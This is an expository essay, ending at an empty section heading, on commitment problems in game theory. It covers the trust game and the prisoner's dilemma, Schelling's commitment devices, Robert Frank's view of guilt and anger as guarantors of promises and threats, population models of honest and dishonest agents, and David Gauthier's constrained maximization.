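# Moral emotions and constrained maximization as commitment devices

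## Why an agent that always maximizes is hard to trust

A commitment problem arises when an agent would gain by binding itself now to do something it will later have reason not to do. For example, someone who needs a loan would gladly bind himself to repay it, because otherwise nobody will lend to him. Once he has the money, though, repaying it is simply a loss. A lender who foresees this won't lend, and both miss a deal they wanted. A commitment device is anything that gets the agent to do the later act and lets others expect it, such as a contract or collateral. In the 1980s, two writers looked for such a device inside the agent. The economist Robert Frank found it in moral emotions such as guilt and anger, and the philosopher David Gauthier found it in a disposition to keep fair agreements, which he argued a rational agent would adopt. A game with two moves shows the problem they were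 both trying to solve.

### The trust game

The economist Matthijs van Veelen, in a post for Cambridge University Press, describes a simple setting for the game. One player has a resource but can't use it, and the other would know how to use it but has none. Suppose this is a one-shot game, meaning that they meet only once and no reputation carries over. If the first player declines to deal, each ends with 1. If the first player trusts the second and hands the resource over, the second can honor that trust, which leaves each with 2, or exploit it, taking 3 and leaving the first player with 0.

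We can work out what happens by reasoning from the last choice back to the first, which game theorists call backward induction. Suppose the second player is what Gauthier called a straightforward maximizer, an agent that at each choice does whatever has the best expected outcome by its own goals. Once it holds the resource, it exploits, because that gives it 3 rather than 2. The first player foresees this and declines, because declining gives it 1 and trusting would give it 0. Each player gets 1, although each could have had 2.

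Both the maximizer and its partner lose. The maximizer never gets to make the choice that would have earned it 3. Promising not to take the 3 does not help, because the promise does not change the payoffs, so the first player's calculation stays the same.

The reasoning is much older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) quotes David Hume's story of two neighboring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Neither feels any kindness toward the other. The farmer who would have to help first expects no help in return, so each works alone and both lose their harvests.

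The result also doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, describe a version where the first player can send 3 euros, which are doubled before they reach the second player. If the second player returns 4 of the 6, both come out ahead. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects selfishness sends nothing. In laboratory versions, people do send money back. More generally, Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that an unselfish act lowers fitness, but being committed to the act can raise it, because the commitment changes how others behave.

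### What guilt does to the numbers

Brennan, Güth and Kliemt (1997), in *Trust in the Shadow of the Courts*, give the second player in the same game a conscience by subtracting a fixed amount from that player's payoff for exploiting. Multiplying their payoffs by three gives the ones used above. If guilt reduces the payoff for exploiting from 3 to 3 − *g*, and honoring is still worth 2, the second player honors the trust whenever *g* is greater than 1. A first player who knows that *g* is greater than 1 hands over the resource, and each player ends with 2.

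With guilt of 1.5, exploiting is worth only 1.5, so the second player does better by honoring the trust, and a player who honors it has nothing to feel guilty about. With guilt of 0.5, exploiting is worth 2.5, so the second player would still exploit, the first player still declines, and the second player earns the same as one who feels no guilt. Brennan and colleagues treat the guilt term as purely subjective and the other payoffs as real resources, so a player who did exploit would still get 3 units of the resource, however bad it felt.

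All this assumes that the first player can tell what sort of partner it has. Suppose instead that it knows only that a stranger will honor trust with probability *p*. Trusting then brings 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*p*, while declining always brings 1. So the first player should trust only if *p* is greater than one half. If it does trust strangers on that basis, any maximizer it meets will get 3. The claim that maximizers end with 1 therefore holds when partners recognize them, or when so few strangers are honest that nobody trusts a stranger.

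The chance of honest treatment has to exceed one half because trusting risks 1 unit to gain 1. If well-placed trust gained the first player only half a unit, from 1 to 1.5, the chance would have to exceed two thirds. In a 1962 definition that Kretschmer cites, the psychologist Morton Deutsch spoke of trust only where misplaced trust loses more than well-placed trust gains. In all such cases, the required chance is above one half.

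The rule also treats taking a risk on a partner like buying a lottery ticket, but people may see the two differently. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser ran a yes-or-no trust game of this kind with about a thousand subjects. Bohnet explains in Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* that taking a risk on another person is very different from taking a risk on nature. The threshold of one half is what an agent indifferent to that difference would require, so it doesn't predict what people will require.

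### When both players choose at once

The better-known relative of the trust game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the two players choose at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an exchange of caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over the cap they have. If each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2 and both together at 3, the payoffs are the same numbers as before (Bill's come first):

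| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Giving is cooperating and keeping is defecting. If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. He gets 1 more by keeping whatever she does, and the same holds for her. Two maximizers therefore keep their caps and end with 1 each.

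Which players need to be able to commit depends on the order of moves. In the trust game, only the second player is tempted; the first would gladly deal with an honest partner and holds back only out of fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted, and Bill would have reason to defect even if he were certain that Rose would cooperate. The economist Thomas Schelling explained what this implies in the 1956 essay that made commitment a subject of its own. If the players move in turn, one must be able to make a binding promise so that the other can safely go first. If they move simultaneously, both must be able to bind themselves.

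The same is true of guilt. Suppose Bill feels guilt *g* if he keeps his cap when Rose has given him hers, and none if she has kept hers too. If he thinks she will give with probability *q*, then giving is worth 2*q* to him and keeping is worth (3 − *g*)*q* + (1 − *q*). Giving is better only when *q* is greater than 1/*g*. With guilt of 1.25 he needs to be more than 80% sure that she will give, and with guilt of 2, more than 50%. So even two people with strong consciences may both keep their caps if each doubts the other. Their guilt turns the dilemma into what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects.

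People seem to respond to the difference between the two games. *Trust Versus Rationality* contrasts their behavior in each, and attributes decisions to trust more to morality, etiquette and social obligation than to weighing gains and losses. This is a reason to be careful when applying experimental results from one game to the other.

### The use of giving up options

An agent choosing alone can ignore an option it does not want, so an extra option can hardly hurt it. But an extra option can hurt when other people act on what they expect the agent to do. If the second player loses the option to exploit, the first player trusts it, and the second player gets 2 instead of 1.

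Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea as a graduate student, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but had not read the book itself. He first worked it out for hard bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, and the seller, who can see this, must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling added that the commitment is weak if it can be bought back, since the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet.

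Promises work on the same principle, except that both sides gain. Schelling's example is the right to be sued, a legal privilege that helps corporations because no one would lend to them or sign contracts with them without it. He also describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on him, but has no way to make the promise binding. The best remedy Schelling could think of was for the prisoner to give the kidnapper grounds for blackmail, either by confessing to something compromising or by doing it in front of him.

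These devices all fit Khan's (2025) definition of a commitment in *A commitment account of norm externalisation*. A commitment is a signal, sent before play, that has two effects. It raises the sender's relative payoff for carrying out some later act, and it raises the receiver's expectation that the sender will carry it out. A deposit that the second player would lose by exploiting the first has the first effect if it is larger than 1, by the same arithmetic as guilt. But if the first player doesn't know about the deposit, it doesn't have the second effect, and the first player still declines.

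Devices outside the agent, such as contracts, hostages and reputation, work on a straightforward maximizer as well as on anybody else, because they change which act is best for it. But each depends on its surroundings. A contract needs a court, and the court must be able to detect a breach. Schelling's vote-buyer cannot see how a bribed voter votes in a secret ballot, and may have to pay according to who wins the election. The court also needs judges. Brennan and colleagues found that courts can make untrustworthy traders behave well even when the judges are no better than the traders, but that occasional mistakes leave the untrustworthy with an advantage whose effects the courts only slow down.

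Reputation deters cheating only when future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating today. Parties can sometimes create future dealings by splitting one transaction into many. Schelling imagined two donors, each willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they take turns giving small installments, neither ever risks more than one installment on the other's good faith. Reputation can't deter cheating in a single, unobserved transaction that can't be divided.

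Devices inside the agent matter most in such transactions. Guilt, pride in one's honor, or a settled disposition to keep one's word can work without a court or a witness, but a feeling is much harder to inspect than a deposit. Schelling mentioned inner devices only in passing, observing that people might make a threat they would lose by carrying out believable by feigning a passion for revenge, an option "most readily available to the truly revengeful." Khan grants that guilt strengthens human commitments but bases the main argument on reputation, since people can lie about their moral convictions.

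### Having a disposition and acting on it

A second player whom others can see to be trustworthy ends with 2, while one whom they can see to be a maximizer ends with 1, so the player does better by being trustworthy. But once the resource has changed hands, honoring brings 2 and exploiting brings 3, so the player does better by exploiting. A disposition can therefore be worth having even if acting on it is a mistake at the moment of action.

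As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier held that agents do better by accepting a theory of rational conduct that tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements, and he concluded that this theory is the correct one. Derek Parfit objected to that second step. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001), he pointed out that it could equally be in someone's interest to be disposed to carry out threats, and that this would not show that carrying one out is rational.

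Gauthier and his critics disagree about which alternative to compare with honoring a commitment. In a 1994 passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2022), Gauthier tests a commitment by whether keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had never made any commitment. In the trust game, honoring passes this test because it gives the agent 2, while the agent would get 1 if it had never won the first player's trust. The critics instead compare the 2 with the 3 the agent could get by not honoring that trust.

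Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle presents the dispute in a pure form. A billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. Forming the intention is clearly worthwhile, but the prize depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that the good reason for intending to drink does not carry over to drinking, and that Gauthier's argument to the contrary fails.

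The two questions are distinct, but an answer to one can affect the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out even a perfectly visible intention if the player would benefit from ignoring it. An agent that reconsiders at the last moment and does whatever then looks best has no trustworthy disposition for others to see, even if it sincerely meant to keep its word. Guilt is less exposed to this problem than a bare resolution. A player who would suffer 1.5 from guilt for exploiting prefers to honor the trust, so if its feelings count among its goals, it can keep maximizing to the last move and still be worth trusting.

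## Guilt and anger as guarantees of promises and threats

Within a few years of one another, several economists came to the idea that a feeling such as guilt can benefit the person who has it. Frank (1988), in *Passions Within Reason*, recalls that he first sketched the idea in the winter of 1981 and thought it was original. He later learned that Schelling had outlined it in a short paper in 1978, George Akerlof had set it out more fully in 1983, and Jack Hirshleifer had developed it further in 1984.

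*On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (Hirshleifer, 1987) gave the idea a useful name. A guarantor agrees to answer for another person's debt, so that a lender will deal with a borrower it would otherwise turn away. An emotion can similarly make a promise or a threat credible. The player who moves last needs such a guarantor, because by then the other side has already acted. Hirshleifer's 1977 note on altruism also dealt with moving last, and is subtitled "The Importance of Having the Last Word."

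According to Frank, an emotion can guarantee a promise only if other people can notice that someone has it, but the earlier writers had not asked whether or how people can do this. Most of his book is about that question. He calls his view the commitment model and contrasts it with the self-interest model, in which people always act efficiently for their own benefit. He uses "rational" and "self-interested" as synonyms, so when he calls an emotion irrational, he means only that it makes people act against their narrow interests.

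Biologists took little notice for a long time. In a post for Cambridge University Press, Van Veelen admits that he read the book, found it convincing, and still went on writing papers about simultaneous prisoner's dilemmas.

### How guilt secures a promise

In *Virtue is a grace*, Ridley (1996) retells Frank's example of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books. The cook could overstate what the food costs, and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. If each expects the other to cheat, either they never open the restaurant, or both cheat for fear of being cheated and the business fails.

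Guilt changes this first by making cheating unpleasant. Frank compares it to hunger. A person with low blood sugar eats because he feels hungry, without having to work out that eating would be good for him. A dieter can resist the feeling, but then he stays hungry. Frank says that in economic terms such a feeling resembles a tax on acting against it, which is how the guilt term *g* worked in the trust game. Since people can choose to pay a tax, he doesn't regard these commitments as strict or irrevocable. A cook with guilt of 1.5 will pass up an extra 1 he could get by cheating, but not an extra 2.

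The timing of guilt also matters, because a cheat gets the money at once, while any damage to his reputation comes later, and people often give too much weight to the present. Collins (2012) stresses this in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. This raises the question of why evolution would produce impatient people and then a feeling to restrain them, when more patience would have been enough. According to Collins, Frank answers that evolution works with what is already there and doesn't find the perfect solution. Collins adds, in an example he admits may not be accurate, that impatience could have helped people before they had many repeated chances to trade, and could still help in some situations. A feeling that restrained impatience only in dealings with others might therefore have been easier to evolve.

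This argument about timing is incomplete. In a one-shot game where nobody will ever find out, cheating has no later penalty for guilt to bring forward, so guilt has to add a penalty of its own.

Partners also have to be able to tell that a person is prone to guilt or anger, so Frank emphasizes bodily signs: posture, breathing rate, the pitch and timbre of the voice, sweating, facial muscle tension, and eye movement. These signs are informative because they are hard to control. People use them all the time to judge one another, for example to tell a strained smile from a sincere one, often without being able to explain how.

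Frank's favorite sign is the blush. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he concedes that a blush may give away a lie and cause great embarrassment, but finds "great advantage in being known to be a blusher" where trust matters. The advantage comes before any lie, when others are deciding whether to deal with the blusher. If they know that he blushes when he lies, they can believe him when he doesn't blush. A person who never blushes may be just as truthful, but his partners have less evidence of it.

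The article's full title is a question about whether a self-interested agent who could choose its own preferences would choose to have a conscience. In the trust game it would, as long as partners could see the conscience. Economists normally take people's tastes as given and work out what those people will do. Frank instead asks which tastes would help people solve commitment problems, and expects people to have them.

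*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017), a review of this line of research, describes Frank's step beyond Schelling as the claim that natural selection shaped passions such as love, sympathy and rage to serve as commitment devices. Frank thinks that some of these emotions are innate, but his argument doesn't require it. They would work just as well if people learned them from their culture, as long as those who had them looked different from those who did not.

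Frank uses a thought experiment to show that people already believe in such differences. You come home from a crowded concert and find that you have lost $1,000 in cash, in an envelope with your name on it. Do you know anyone, not related to you by blood or marriage, who would surely return the money if they found it? Most people say yes. They can't be relying on the person's record, because they would never have heard about it if that person had kept lost money in the past. Frank argues that they rely instead on a belief about the person's motives, and expect that the person would feel terrible about keeping the money.

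The answer may depend on the amount and on whose money it is. Most people think they know far more people who would return $100 than $1,000, and someone who would return $1,000 without hesitation might keep $50,000, as we would expect if guilt works like a tax of limited size. Frank also grants that a friend might return the money out of loyalty but keep a stranger's, and that many people who seemed trustworthy have let their friends down in such situations. The thought experiment shows only that most of us think we can judge character.

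### How anger secures a threat

Frank introduces anger with an example of theft. Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants to steal. If Jones presses charges, he will get the briefcase back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no use for a local reputation for toughness. Pressing charges would therefore leave him $100 worse off than letting the matter go. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase without fear, whatever Jones threatens.

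Smith will leave the briefcase alone if he knows that a theft would make Jones angry enough to give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done. As with guilt, the feeling has to be strong enough. Here, letting Smith get away with the theft has to feel more than $100 worse to Jones than pressing charges.

Guilt makes an honest second player give something up in every deal, because it takes 2 when it could have taken 3. Anger, however, makes Jones give up nothing as long as it deters Smith. When anger fails to deter, the angry person has to bear the full loss from retaliating, and may provoke revenge in turn. Frank opens his first chapter with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two Appalachian families who kept up a blood feud for more than 35 years, although either could have stopped the killing by leaving the latest attack unavenged.

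Anger at unfairness can also help in bargaining. A person who hates one-sided deals can credibly threaten to reject an offer that would leave him better off, so others have reason to offer him more. Frank makes a similar case for envy. *Credible Threats* (2025) develops a theory in which spoken threats work through beliefs and emotions, and can have dramatic effects where standard analysis predicts none.

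Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment, first reported in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, that tested whether anger makes threats more believable. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole sum. Before making an offer, the proposer read a demand from the other player and watched a short video of that player's face, which was either angry or neutral. The angry face led to higher offers when the demand was for 70%, but made no difference when it was for half.

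The guarantor account predicts this result. People often reject less than half in this game, even when they lose money by doing so, so a demand for half is believable without an angry expression. A demand for 70% looks like a bluff, so a guarantor is useful there. However, the player in the video was an actress whom the researchers had trained to look angry, and her message was written in advance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people believe an angry face, but it also shows that an actress could fake one, at least in a brief video with a dollar at stake.

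Frank illustrates why anger has to show with a story from a political rally in Berkeley. A young man under the influence of some drug was sitting on the steps with a blank face when an Irish setter came out of the crowd, sniffed around him, and urinated on his back. He did not move. Frank points out that getting angry by then would have gained him nothing, since his shirt was already wet and he might have been bitten. His problem was that even a dog could see in advance that he would do nothing, whereas most people avoid such treatment just by looking normal.

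### Why the feeling has to be real

If the appearance of honesty attracts partners, an opportunist will want to appear honest and still cheat whenever it is safe. Frank's reply begins by separating honesty from prudence. A diner who tips well at his regular restaurant is being prudent, because he is buying good service for next time. The usual defense of honesty as the best policy covers such cases well, since it appeals to the risk of getting caught and the value of a good reputation. But it gives him no reason to tip in a distant city where he will never eat again.

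Frank argues that leaving the tip helps to maintain the diner's character. He holds that honesty needs practice, and that few people can remain capable of it if they often behave as opportunists. People at home will never hear about the missing tip, but they may notice how a habit of such conduct changes the diner. Frank applied the argument to his own taxes. It still annoyed him when a plumber asked for cash, but he called paying tax "an investment in maintaining an honest predisposition" (quoted in Warsh, 1989, *How Selfish Are People—Really?*). He didn't claim to know for certain whether the investment brought in more than he could safely have kept from the government, only that the evidence suggested it might.

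This is also why Frank thinks the material gain goes to people who don't aim at it. Someone who is honest only because it usually benefits him has the same reason to cheat when cheating is plainly safe, and no feeling that would hold him back. A partner who looks for signs of such a feeling won't find any. Frank compares aiming at the gain to trying to be spontaneous, where the effort itself gets in the way.

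In Frank's account, calculation can still guide which habits a person takes up before temptation arises. Frank hoped that his answer to the question "What's in it for me?" would persuade even hardened cynics. Someone might therefore begin to cultivate honesty for gain, as long as guilt stops him by the time he is tempted. This is harder than Frank makes it sound, because a person who values his honesty for what he gains from it has a reason to check whether he is benefiting, and to give it up if he isn't.

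A review in The New York Review of Books in May 1989 complained that Frank shifts between claiming that people care less about material gain than economists suppose and claiming that they do get it, but by a roundabout route. The claims are compatible, because people can be moved by other things and still gain materially. But the complaint has some force where Frank describes his taxes as an investment, because that makes material gain a motive again.

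Ridley puts the cynic's version more sharply, saying that on Frank's account altruism is "an investment in a stock called trustworthiness." But he also gives what seems to be the best reply, which is that a traveler who tips a waiter she will never see again gets nothing back, even in the long run. She tips because she has sentiments that benefit her elsewhere, and she can't have them without sometimes doing real good at a loss to herself.

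Moral emotions can get people killed. Frank's most striking example of unselfishness, as the New York Review recounts it, is three television technicians who were shot dead when they tried to rescue a woman from a gunman in Manhattan in 1982. Their courage did them no good, so Frank can claim only that people with such impulses do better on average. No one had offered the three men a deal because they were brave, either. To treat their rescue attempt as a drawback of being trustworthy, we have to assume that sympathy for strangers and guilt about cheating occur together, and that natural selection couldn't easily have produced one without the other.

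### How many honest agents a population can support

Frank admits that agents do best if they seem trustworthy without being so. A simple model shows how the number of agents who can do this depends on how much effort others need to detect them.

Suppose a population contains honest agents, who always cooperate, and dishonest agents, who always defect, and the two look alike at first glance. They meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. By giving up 0.5 units of payoff, an honest agent can examine possible partners closely enough to find another honest agent and deal only with it. Whichever type earns more becomes more common over time.

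An honest agent who scrutinizes partners earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If *h* is the honest share of the population, an honest agent who doesn't scrutinize earns 2 with probability *h* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*h*. Scrutiny therefore raises an honest agent's average earnings only when 2*h* is less than 1.5, or *h* is below 75%.

Below that share, honest agents scrutinize potential partners and deal only with one another. Dishonest agents must therefore deal with each other and earn 1, so the honest share grows. Above 75%, honest agents stop scrutinizing. A dishonest agent then earns 3 when it meets an honest one and 1 when it meets another dishonest one, for an average of 3*h* + (1 − *h*), or 1 + 2*h*. This is 1 more than the 2*h* that honest agents earn, so the honest share shrinks.

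| Honest share | What honest agents do | Honest agents earn | Dishonest agents earn | Honest share then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | scrutinize | 1.5 | 1 | grows |
| 70% | scrutinize | 1.5 | 1 | grows |
| 80% | take their chances | 1.6 | 2.6 | shrinks |
| 90% | take their chances | 1.8 | 2.8 | shrinks |

The population therefore settles at 75% honest, whether it starts above or below that share. At that share, honest agents do equally well whether or not they scrutinize, so some may scrutinize while others don't. Suppose that partners meet at random, that scrutinizers who reject a dishonest partner pair up with each other, and that the rejected agents also pair up with each other. A dishonest agent then earns 1 + 2*x*, where *x* is its chance of meeting an honest agent who doesn't scrutinize. It earns the same 1.5 as everyone else when *x* is one quarter, which happens when one in three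 honest agents doesn't scrutinize.

In the long run, honest and dishonest people both earn 1.5, compared with 2 in a population where everyone is honest and 1 in a population where no one is. The model can therefore explain why honesty survives in a competitive world, but it doesn't support the claim that honest people typically do better than cheats.

*Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of the instructor's manual to Frank's economics textbook, confirms the reasoning by solving the same problem with larger numbers. Mutual cooperation pays each player 6, mutual defection pays 4, exploiting a cooperator pays 8, and being exploited pays 0. For a price of 1, cooperators can buy goggles that let them recognize one another. They earn 5 with goggles and 6*h* without them, where *h* is the cooperators' share of the population, so they stop buying when *h* reaches five sixths. Defectors earn 4 below that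 threshold, and their share falls, but above it they earn 4 + 4*h* and their share rises.

That population settles at about 83% honest, compared with 75% under the standard payoffs, because its relative cost of scrutiny is lower. When exploited cooperators get nothing, the honest share settles at 1 − *c*/*R*, where *c* is the cost of scrutiny and *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation. The goggles cost one sixth of *R*, while scrutiny at 0.5 costs one quarter of it.

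The manual also shows how honest agents can die out. If defectors earned 5.5 from dealing with one another, they would do better than the cooperators whatever the population mix, because cooperators with goggles earn 5. With the standard payoffs, the honest survive only if 2 − *c* exceeds 1, which means scrutiny must cost less than 1. At a cost of 0.1, the population settles at 95% honest, and at 0.9 it settles at 55%.

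Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, describes the opposite extreme, in which every defector is born with a letter D on his forehead. Honest people could then avoid defectors without effort, and defectors would vanish.

If guilt is what makes the honest agents cooperate, an agent with guilt *g* must also believe that its partner will cooperate with a probability above 1/*g*. An honest agent who has scrutinized its partner needs guilt of just over 1. In a population that is 75% honest, one who hasn't scrutinized its partner needs guilt of more than 1.33, or it too will defect, out of caution.

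### Why a perfect mimic does not take over

A perfect mimic would be a dishonest agent that no scrutiny could expose. Honest agents would then have to accept partners without knowing whether they were honest. They would earn 2*h* while the mimics earned 1 + 2*h*, and honesty would die out. Frank has to explain why this hasn't happened.

Frank acknowledges that some people lie convincingly. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in the man's face but thought he would keep his word. Frank also notes that even trained examiners with lie detectors can't be certain that someone is lying.

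Frank explains this by analogy with butterflies. Monarchs taste bad, and predators have learned to avoid their wing markings. Viceroys have similar markings, which protect them without the resources needed to produce the taste. If mimics could copy the markings exactly, immediately and without using any resources, they would come to outnumber monarchs, and predators would no longer have any reason to avoid the markings. Frank concludes that where a signal and its imitations have coexisted for a long time, perfect imitation must either be slow or require a lot of resources. He applies the same reasoning to the signs of emotion, which people would have stopped relying on long ago if they had no value.

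Frank doesn't expect the fakers to disappear either, because in a world without liars nobody would bother to check, and the first liar would do very well. He expects an uneasy balance between honest people and fakers, as in the model.

Even a signal that isn't physical can be hard to fake if it takes enough time and effort to acquire. Warsh gives Frank's example of the Quakers, who grew rich on a reputation for honest dealing. Becoming a Quaker takes so much time and effort that nobody would do it just for a chance to cheat, so a Quaker is very likely to be honest. Warsh writes that an actor can fake facial expressions and tone of voice for a few minutes but not for longer.

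Collins doubts that emotion is hard enough to fake. He points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy, and that if fakers fail mainly because people find them out and talk, then reputation, rather than emotion, keeps people honest. Frank himself appeals to reputation when he argues that most people despise liars and go to some trouble to warn others about them. But reputation restrains a straightforward maximizer as well as anyone, so the more honesty it accounts for, the less we need emotion to explain. Collins also thinks that Frank gives too little credit to ordinary calculation. People adapt their behavior to the chance of getting caught, and those with higher IQs are more trustworthy, though Collins sees no sign that they are more emotional.

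The butterfly argument does support the conclusion that if people have used the signs of emotion for a very long time, the signs have probably been right often enough to be worth using. It doesn't establish how often they are right, or whether they would stay as accurate if someone found an easier way to imitate them.

### What the theory needs from the reading of character

Frank writes that a rough estimate of a person's character is useful, just as a forecast of a 20% chance of rain is useful to someone planning a day outdoors. This is right for a single decision in the trust game, since the first player only needs to be more than 50% sure that its partner is trustworthy.

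The population model is more demanding, because it assumes that anyone who pays for scrutiny can be certain of the result. Suppose that only nine in ten of the partners who pass are honest. Partners who pass are worth 1.8 on average, so an agent who has paid 0.5 to find them is left with 1.3. If only three in four are honest, the agent is left with 1, which it could have had by dealing with nobody. Scrutiny that costs 0.5 is therefore worthwhile only if more than three quarters of the people who pass are honest, and the dishonest people who pass earn 3 each time. Whether people can judge strangers that accurately is a question for experiments.

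The model also assumes that an agent gives up 0.5 for the whole search, however rare honest partners are. That makes sense for goggles, which an agent buys once and can use on everybody, but less sense for conversation, where each new person takes time. If an honest agent instead loses *c* on every candidate it examines, it will examine 1/*h* of them on average to find an honest one, and end up with 2 − *c*/*h*. With *c* at 0.5, this is never more than the 2*h* it could expect from choosing a partner at random, so nobody gains by scrutinizing and honesty dies out. With *c* at 0.2, honest agents do better than dishonest ones once they make up more than 20% of the population, and their share then rises to about 89%. Below 20%, searching takes so much of their payoff that their share shrinks. A low *c* can therefore keep an honest population honest, but a few honest agents in a dishonest population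 could not spread unless they had some other way to find each other, such as living close together.

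## Constrained maximization as a rational disposition

Frank's honest agents keep their word because breaking it would make them feel bad. Someone who never feels guilty has no such reason, and David Gauthier wanted an argument that would apply even to that person. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he defends morality as a rational, impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. He tries to derive it from the theory of rational choice alone, without assuming that people care about one another.

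Gauthier is arguing against the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant after the other side has done its part (*Game Theory and Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The second player in the trust game faces the same choice. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to force people to keep their covenants. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, describes Gauthier as replacing the sovereign with an agreement that rational people keep voluntarily.

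Gauthier thinks constraint is useful only where maximizing leaves everyone with less than they could have had, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a perfectly competitive market, as Chiotis explains, people who each pursue their own gain already reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Gauthier calls such a market a morally free zone.

### What a constrained maximizer does

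Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes Gauthier's two-part definition of a constrained maximizer. First, she is prepared to follow a joint plan only if, were everyone to follow it, she would do at least as well as if everyone maximized on their own, and would get close to what a fair bargain would give her. Second, she actually does her share only if she expects more from doing so, given how likely she thinks the others are to do theirs, than she would get if nobody cooperated.

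In the exchange of caps, the plan is for both Bill and Rose to give. The plan is beneficial because each would get 2 rather than 1, and fair because their positions are the same. Suppose Rose is a constrained maximizer. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that Bill will give, giving is worth 1.6 to her, which is more than the 1 she would get if neither gave, so she gives. If she thinks the chance is only 30%, giving is worth 0.6 and she keeps her cap.

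If there is an 80% chance that Bill will give, Rose would get 2.6 on average by keeping her cap and 1.6 by giving it. A straightforward maximizer would compare these two amounts. Rose's constraint is that she instead compares the 1.6 with what each of them would get if neither cooperated.

A constrained maximizer's cooperation depends on what she expects of others, so she is not a dupe. Among people she expects to defect, she acts as a straightforward maximizer would and, in Gauthier's words, quoted by Mintoff, "does not play into their hands." She can still misjudge a partner or regret a deal with an honest one. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, quotes Gauthier's admission that she may have to do her part even when she would have been better off never entering the arrangement.

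### What counts as a fair bargain

Gauthier tests fairness by a bargaining rule he calls minimax relative concession. Each party claims the most it could get from the deal without leaving anyone worse off than they would be without one, and then gives up part of that claim. Under this rule, the fair outcome is the one that makes the largest fraction anyone gives up as small as possible. For example, suppose a cook and a bookkeeper can make $90 together and nothing apart, but a creditor will take anything the bookkeeper earns above $45. The cook claims $90 and the bookkeeper claims $45. If they split the money equally, the cook gives up half his claim and the bookkeeper gives up nothing. If the cook takes $60 and the bookkeeper $30, each gives up one third. This is the fair split under the rule, because any other would make one of them give up more than a third.

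Other rules give different answers, such as John Nash's, which maximizes the product of the two gains and would give each of them $45. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's rule is the most widely used in game theory, but no rule meets every condition we might want for a fair bargain. Two constrained maximizers who accept different rules could therefore each find the other's offer unfair and fail to reach a deal. All these rules also divide only the gains from cooperating, so a person who can contribute nothing has no claim under them. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, as Mintoff points out, any adequate rule requires both players to cooperate, so the rest of the argument doesn't depend on which rule is best.

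### When everyone can see who is constrained

Gauthier next asks which disposition an agent would do better to have, before any particular deal comes up. He first assumes that dispositions are transparent, meaning that everyone can see who is constrained. A maximizer then finds nobody willing to cooperate and always gets 1. If a share *r* of the population is constrained, a constrained agent gets 2 when it meets one of them and 1 when it meets anyone else, for an average of 1 + *r* (1.3 if 30% are constrained). The constrained agent never does worse than the maximizer, and it does equally well only if nobody else is constrained.

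Mintoff finds that even in this simple case, Rose and Bill can each know the other's disposition without knowing what the other will do. Rose will give if she expects Bill to give, and Bill will give if he expects Rose to. They may both give, or they may both keep their caps while waiting for a reason to give.

We could close the gap by defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers, but that definition is circular. Richmond Campbell suggested a better solution, which is to find another property that constrained maximizers have and maximizers lack. One candidate is being ready to cooperate when the other player already has. If Rose and Bill both have this property, and each cooperates with anyone who has it, both give.

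The philosopher Peter Danielson approached the problem by writing players as computer programs that can read one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program that directly implements Gauthier's description may never make a move when it meets its own copy, but Danielson wrote an approximation that cooperates with itself. The problem therefore seems to be in the wording of the definition, which Gauthier could correct without giving up the idea.

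### When others can see it only in part

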